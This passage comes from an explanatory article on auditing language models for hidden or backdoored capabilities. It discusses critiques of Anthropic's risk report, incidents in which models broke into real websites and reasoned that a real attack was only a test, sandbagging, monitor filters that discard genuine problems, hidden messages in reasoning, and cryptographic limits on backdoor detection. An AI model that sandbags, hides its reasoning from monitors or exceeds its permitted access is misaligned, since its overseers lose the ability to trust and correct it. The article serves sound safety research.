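This is a sensible way around the problem of coverage, but it answers a narrower question than whether a model has hidden capabilities. A model that could write a dangerous recipe if given an unusual request, but had never received that request, would have no covert capability in Anthropic's sense, because it wouldn't be intentionally undermining anything. Anthropic treats deliberately planted misalignment separately, arguing that a capable backdoor would be difficult to insert without being noticed and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe that way.

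### What critics say about that case

Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but he doesn't find the evidence very strong because it comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise and do badly on deliberately. He accepts that the NLA results offer some reassurance on this point. He also objects to how much the argument relies on written reasoning, since the argument would fail if a model could tell when nobody was reading.

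Another reason for caution is that, according to Redwood Research, Anthropic accidentally exposed written reasoning to training rewards when training Claude Opus 4 as well as the later models.

A more basic objection is that evidence of misbehaviour helps only if someone looks at it. Mowshowitz notes that the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of Anthropic's tests, and that in three incidents they broke into real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a retrospective review. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office dates the earliest incident to April 2026 and the start of the review to July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The models hadn't hidden anything, and the transcripts were available to anyone at the company for about three months.

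The letter also criticises Anthropic for relying on transcripts. In one incident, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself they weren't. The letter had asked for evidence other than transcripts that could rule out this kind of reasoning.

The monitoring of Anthropic's internal use has a similar weakness. According to Mowshowitz, a second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, which makes the output manageable for researchers, who review around 50 cases a week. In two of the categories Anthropic measured, this stage also discarded most of the genuine problems. This would matter less if the discards were random, because a repeated problem would eventually get through, but it would be serious if the filter always discarded the same kind of problem.

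No outside body reviewed the August report before publication. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given METR (2026), an independent evaluator, an unredacted version of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 to review. In that report, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also assessed internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and access to their most capable models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Outside assessors have therefore also relied largely on what models write and what developers tell them.

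### Two laboratories change course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses a concrete safety problem, finds a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest method first. Earlier that year, the team had given SAEs a lower priority after simple probes detected harmful requests better than SAEs did.

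In Lindsey's update of December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift, putting monitoring and the causes of unwanted behaviour ahead of full decomposition. Both teams had been among the most active in developing dictionaries, and they now judge a method by whether it helps with a particular problem.

The audits support that decision. Investigators got useful explanations from internal tools when they started from a strange answer in Russian or a rigged calculator, but much less when they used a general dictionary to look for anything suspicious. But the new priorities leave fewer researchers working towards an inventory that could reveal a capability even when no behaviour points to it.

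### What planted faults reveal about unplanned ones

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults are easier to find than natural ones because narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces, such as those in the adapters that Shone and Dunlap audited.

Planted faults can also be harder to detect than faults that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about when or how to do it. A model that sandbagged on its own would probably have to reason about it, and auditors might read or otherwise detect that reasoning. The trained models also may not have clearly represented that they were underperforming, which would leave less for a deception probe to detect.

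*AuditBench* suggests that the way a model acquires a fault affects how often auditors find it. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. The two types were trained differently but had the same 14 behaviours and started from the same base model. A success rate measured on planted behaviours may therefore not apply to accidental ones.

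Failures are more informative, because if a tool misses a fault that researchers planted simply, without trying to defeat the tool, auditors have good reason not to rely on it for subtler faults. The general-text SAE, which had no feature for reward-model bias, failed in this way.

Auditors have found some faults that nobody planted, including the language switching in Claude Opus 4.6 and the misleading line from Mythos Preview. In both cases, the odd behavior had already appeared in a transcript, and internal tools helped to explain it. Neither case tested whether auditors could find a capability that had never been active.

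## What can be proved about an audit's coverage?

An auditing game measures how often auditors find planted faults. A proof could in principle cover faults that nobody planted or thought of, if its assumptions hold for the model. The table lists six things that auditors might hope to prove, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What auditors would prove | What they would have to assume |
|---|---|
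| A named feature is rarer than some limit in a body of text | A perfect detector for it, and independent samples |
| A finding would survive a given change of dictionary | They know the feature's true direction, and the dictionary changes little |
| The model has nothing that a fixed list of tests would catch | Each test works as intended |
| A dictionary stays accurate on every input close to a given one | A definition of "close", and a layer small enough to verify |
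| A dictionary contains every feature active in the recorded data | Exactly sparse data in which every combination of features occurs |
| The model behaves acceptably on all inputs | An explanation accurate enough to keep errors small through every layer |

The limit on a named feature's frequency is the 3/n rule, which covers only features that auditors can already detect.

### Would a finding survive a new dictionary?

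A different threshold or a retrained dictionary can reverse an auditor's conclusion. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, ask when this can't happen. One measure they examine, feature dimensionality, estimates how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. The values for all features should add up to about the width of the layer. In toy models with 30 dimensions and 400 features, the total was always within 0.3% of 30. When the researchers ignored features with short vectors, the total was as much as 24.8% below 30, so the choice of threshold alone produced an apparent failure.

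They replace such measures with smoothed versions and prove limits on how much these can change when the weights change. One of them changes by at most 0.65/√λ times the change in the weights, where λ sets the amount of smoothing. If λ = 0.01 and the weights change by 0.001, the measure changes by at most 0.0065.

They also prove certificates that a dictionary contains a feature, meaning that some entry has a cosine of at least t with the feature's true direction. Suppose t is 0.9 and the best entry in one dictionary has a cosine of 0.97 with the feature. If a second dictionary has an entry within a distance of 0.05 of that one, the second entry's cosine with the feature is at least 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92, so the second dictionary also contains the feature.

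Tajfar and Tajfar tested the certificates on artificial data with 384 known features in 100 dimensions. They issued 43,838 certificates on perturbed copies of an artificial dictionary, and none was wrong. But when they trained three SAEs with different seeds, they could not use the certificates to carry any feature over from one dictionary to another. At a threshold of 0.927, 55.47% of the features were in only one or two of the three dictionaries. The researchers' pairwise counts imply that at most 23 of the 384 were in all three.

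The strict threshold accounts for much of this disagreement. At a threshold of 0.8, each dictionary contained at least 97% of the features. The average cosine between a feature and its best match differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds. The three SAEs were therefore about equally good, but each matched a different set of features very closely.

The certificates failed because the dictionaries moved too much. Even between the middle and the end of one training run, the entries near a typical feature moved by 21 to 22 degrees, while a typical feature was only 2.8 to 4.5 degrees from the threshold. The certificates also require the feature's true direction, which an auditor of a real model would not know. At present they are more useful for research on dictionaries than for audits.

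### What a fixed list of tests can rule out

Auditors can prove that adding a test to a fixed list cannot let any more hidden behaviours pass every test, because a behaviour that failed an earlier test still fails it. This holds however good or bad the new test is.

No finite list of tests is complete if hidden behaviour can concern an unlimited range of subjects, because some subject will always go untested. A real model accepts only prompts of limited length, so a list of every possible prompt would be finite and complete, but nobody could run it.

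Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of flagging a clean model, there is a 64% chance that at least one flags it.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, show why auditors have to specify the task when they look for hidden information. To measure what a model may have hidden in its written reasoning, they compare two agents of similar ability, a receiver that can decode the hidden content and a sentinel that can't. Suppose both pass 50% of some programming tests without the reasoning, and with it the receiver passes 80% and the sentinel 60%. The receiver gains 30 percentage points and the sentinel 10, so the difference of 20 points measures how much the hidden content helps on these tests.

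The gap depends on the task. A message that hides hints for programming tests would produce no gap if the auditors scored the agents on history questions. The gap also depends on the sentinel, since a more capable one might decode the message. A gap of zero is therefore evidence only that the message hides nothing useful for that task from that sentinel.

Internal audits face the same restriction, because auditors can use only what their tests extract from the activations they record.

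### Checking every input near a given one

Auditors usually check an SAE on recorded text, but slightly different text can activate different latents. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a request whose most active latents were about growing a pathogen. After a small change of wording, the most active latents were about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. Swapping one word for a synonym could replace roughly 9 of the 20 most active latents in GPT-2's SAEs, averaged over layers, and 2 or 3 in Gemma 2 2B's.

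Testing individual rewordings can't exclude a worse one, so Ladner and Althoff used a formal verifier, a program that proves bounds for a whole set of inputs at once:

1. For each word in a sentence, they took the starting vectors of its synonyms, together with every blend of those vectors. The resulting set contains every synonym version of the sentence.
2. They built a corresponding set of activations at one layer.
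3. The verifier then proved a limit on the difference between the activation and the SAE's reconstruction anywhere in that set. A binary search found the smallest limit it could prove.

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier typically proved that no coordinate was off by more than 1. Rewording a sentence changed the activations by about as much, so even this guarantee is loose. The proved limits grew in later layers. The errors that the researchers found by searching for bad inputs also grew, so the verifier's overestimates can't be the only reason for the larger limits.

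Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE at layer 6 to make it easier to verify, which lowered the provable error by about 90%. Even so, they could prove only that two or three of the 20 most active latents would remain among the top 20. The SAE may not be the cause, because GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym swaps.

The proofs cover one layer at a time. A verifier can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff rebuilt the set at each layer from the activations of sample inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) develop a related method for attention that can certify, for example, that the tokens that receive the most attention stay the same throughout a small neighbourhood of an input.

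These methods could protect auditors from misreading an active capability, but they offer little protection against a dormant one, because a set of synonyms for an ordinary sentence doesn't contain the password that activates it.

### When do data determine their dictionary?

A dictionary that contained every feature in the recorded data would give a much stronger guarantee. Peng and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, only one dictionary fits the data. An older theorem, from Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), also gives a number of samples that is enough. The theorem assumes that every data point is an exact sum of at most k out of m directions, and that two different sums of this kind never give the same point. Given enough data, any other list of m directions that reproduces every point, using at most k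 at a time, must be the same list apart from order and scale.

The theorem doesn't depend on how someone obtained the second list, and the second list doesn't have to satisfy the no-ambiguity condition in advance. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Take all the data points that use one particular set of k features. They lie in a k-dimensional slice of the space.
2. Let S be the number of ways to choose k features out of m. The competing dictionary also has S possible sets of k entries. If the slice contains at least k × S points, then at least k of those points must use the same set in the competing dictionary.
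3. If the points are in general position, any k of them determine the slice. The competing set therefore spans the same slice.
4. This is true for every set of k features. The way the slices intersect then fixes the individual directions, as it did for the planes in Peng and colleagues' case of two active features.

This argument needs k × S points in each of S slices, or k × S² data points in total. Hillar and Sommer show that if the features' strengths are random, k + 1 points per slice are enough, for a total of (k + 1) × S.

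With 10 features, two of them active at a time, S is 45 and 135 samples are enough. The 384 features in Tajfar and Tajfar's experiment, with three active at a time, require about 37 million samples by the same calculation. With 10,000 features and 20 active at a time, the figure is about 8 × 10⁶² samples. For comparison, a trillion tokens a second since the Big Bang would total about 4 × 10²⁹ tokens.

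These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Tajfar and Tajfar trained each SAE on only about five million points, almost always with the three features at equal strength, so their data didn't satisfy the theorem. The SAEs still found nearly all the features at a cosine of 0.8. Dictionary learning can therefore work when the theorem doesn't apply, but then auditors can't use the theorem to show that it worked.

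A real model breaks some of the assumptions, and auditors can't check the others:

| Assumption | In a trained language model |
|---|---|
| Each activation is an exact sum of feature directions | SAEs commonly leave 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained, and some features may be curved |
| The auditors know m and k | Nobody knows either number |
| Every set of k features occurs | Many sets can't occur, such as one with "cat" but not "animal" |
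| The features' strengths vary independently | A skill may be active only together with the feature for its password |
| Different sparse sums never coincide | Two features that point in opposite directions break this, and checking the rest requires the true directions |
| Training finds a dictionary that reproduces every point | Three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested failed to find the features even with enough latents |

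With 10,000 features and k = 20, even auditors who knew the true directions would have to check about 10¹¹² sets of 40 directions to see whether they cancel.

An auditor can't dismiss opposite pairs as a technicality, because they are a cheap way for a model to store a rare feature.

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would cover only features that are active somewhere in the data, which excludes dormant ones.

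### Proofs about behaviour on all inputs

Auditors would need a proof about the weights to cover inputs they have never run. The simplest proof is to run every possible input. A model that picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 has about 16.8 million inputs, and a computer can run them all, but a language model has far too many.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduces a shorter method of proof, which uses an explanation of the model to avoid checking most of the cases. In the method, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, a program takes the model's weights and the explanation and computes a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is poor. A better explanation gives a higher bound or needs less computation, so the proof also tests the explanation.

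The 2024 work proved such bounds for one-layer transformers without MLPs, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle was the part of the weights where the researchers found no structure. A worst-case proof has to assume that each unexplained piece does as much harm as possible, and these assumed harms add up.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct such proofs without writing a new one by hand for each model. It starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one list of latents. If the reconstruction is off by at most ε before a layer, then after the layer it is off by at most

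K × ε + τ,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and τ is the new error that the layer adds. Part of τ comes from latents that interact inside the same neuron.

The factor K makes it difficult to prove useful bounds for deep models. If each of 32 layers could multiply an error by 1.2, an error in the first layer could grow about 340-fold, or about four billion-fold if each layer could double it. Real errors may partly cancel, but a worst-case proof can't assume they will. On TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

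The same work reduces part of the error by adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training that encourages each neuron to depend mainly on one latent at a time. When the researchers kept only the strongest latent at each neuron, the penalised crosscoder retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Stronger penalties made the full reconstruction worse.

Other researchers use verifiers to find circuits, which are small parts of a network that carry out a task, and to prove that a circuit agrees with the full model over a region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this approach and compact proofs still work only on small models.

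Even a tight bound on average accuracy would not rule out a secret trigger. A model that misbehaved on only one of the roughly 10⁴⁶ nine-token strings would have an average accuracy of about 1 − 10⁻⁴⁶ on those strings. To rule out a trigger, a proof would have to limit how badly the model can behave on its worst input, which is harder than bounding the average.

### How much influence can the discarded detail have?

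Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a research programme to bound the effect of whatever an explanation leaves out. They borrow from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at different levels of detail. Physicists can often describe a material without tracking every atom, because most atomic details have little effect on its large-scale behaviour. Renormalisation identifies which details matter more at larger scales and which matter less.

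For a neural network, researchers would first need a suitable notion of scale. A small SAE might have one latent for scientists, for example, while a larger SAE has separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Researchers would then look for conditions under which an explanation at one scale can safely ignore finer details. Greenspan and colleagues hope for guarantees, or at least a warning when no guarantee is possible.

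A bound from Greenspan and colleagues' research agenda would limit the effect of an SAE's residual on the model's behaviour, which is what matters about the residual. But the agenda depends on small details having small effects, and a password is a small detail with a large effect. An audit would most plausibly benefit from a method that recognised such exceptions. The work is still an agenda, so auditors can't yet apply such a bound to a language model.

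### A game between an attacker and a defender

Computer scientists have also studied whether any audit could guarantee detection. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a game about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. For simplicity, a model here is a function that answers yes or no. The game has four steps:

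1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a clean function.
2. A random draw from that source selects the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the clean function on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. The defender can inspect the function completely and has to decide which of the two cases it is.

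The random trigger is essential because attackers who could choose the trigger could pick any two functions that disagree on some input, and the defender would have no way to tell which was clean.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of winning depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best chance of winning the defender can guarantee is below 100% by an amount proportional to ε times the VC dimension, with a minimum of 50%, the same as guessing. The VC dimension also largely determines how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the class.

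The defender's strategy relies on learning. The defender trains new functions, each on its own set of the suspect function's answers, and keeps the sets small enough that most are unlikely to include an altered answer. The new functions then vote on the input in question. If the majority disagrees with the suspect function, the defender reports a backdoor.

A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. Suppose it is eight billion and the backdoor changes one answer in a trillion. The proof allows about 200 billion samples for each new function and guarantees that the defender is right at least 88% of the time. If the backdoor changes one answer in ten trillion, the guarantee rises to about 99%. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, unlike in a search through ordinary text, because the altered function has to be a stranger exception to an otherwise normal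 pattern. It also helps that the defender is given the trigger.

The strategy behind this theorem takes far too much computation to use. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently, but neural networks in general have no such guarantee. Christiano and colleagues show that, under two cryptographic assumptions, deliberately planted behaviour can be infeasible to detect even for a defender who has the whole network and the triggering input. The assumptions are that some calculations are easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse, and that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that only its behaviour remains visible. Cryptographers rely on assumptions of this kind but haven't proved them.

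### Defences that look at the mechanism

Some simple classes of models have fast defences that involve no learning. A decision tree works through a series of questions about the input, and each answer leads to another question or to a final output. Suppose a backdoor changes the output on at most one in 2⁶⁰ inputs. The original and backdoored trees give different outputs on every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both trees. Those inputs are rare enough only if the two paths together contain at least 60 questions, so one path must contain at least 30.

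A random input rarely follows such a long path in a tree of moderate size. With 1,000 possible endings, the chance is below one in a million. The attacker had to choose the clean tree before learning the trigger, so the long path is almost certainly in the altered tree. The defender only has to count the questions along the given input's path.

A similar defence for language models might look for an internal mechanism that is active on one input but almost never on others. A counterexample by Thomas Read, which Christiano and colleagues include, shows why checking each part separately may fail. He found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, in which every gate receives each possible combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs. Only the way the gates work together is unusual. A capability built from common features could be hard to notice for the same reason.

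### Do the limits apply to capabilities that nobody planted?

The impossibility result assumes a skilled adversary who plans the concealment. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC, the research centre behind the paper, considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction. The essay is about a model that behaves well in training and badly later, but the point also applies to a skill that a model picks up by accident, because ordinary training doesn't reward scrambling the skill to hide it.

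Auditors who work with the developer can also examine the training data and saved versions of the model, which the defender in the game lacks. In the cryptographic construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor, and ARC suggests that a record of training might help in a similar way.

However, a network can be hard to understand even if nobody scrambled it. ARC notes that most trained networks remain largely opaque despite years of interpretability research, and treats obfuscation in this informal sense as a possible problem in practice. A record of training may also be less useful than a secret key, which reveals the backdoor directly. The record may contain trillions of tokens, with no indication of which ones the model learned the skill from.

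The encouraging results don't carry over easily either. The learning-based defence works because the trigger is random, so copies trained on other inputs are unlikely to reproduce the hidden behaviour. If an ordinary tendency of training produced the behaviour, the copies might acquire it too, and their vote would match the suspect model's output. The game also assumes a clean function for comparison, but a model that learned a skill in pretraining may never have had a clean version. Finally, the defender has to judge an input it has already received, whereas auditors have to find a dormant capability before anyone supplies its trigger.

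The cryptographic result is therefore weak evidence that accidental capabilities are hard to find. It matters more for the limits of what auditors can guarantee. If its assumptions hold, no efficient procedure can guarantee detection for every possible network, so a guarantee for a particular model would have to use something specific about that model, most obviously its training record. ARC proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender can see how the attacker produced the function, or in which the clean function must come from training on a dataset.
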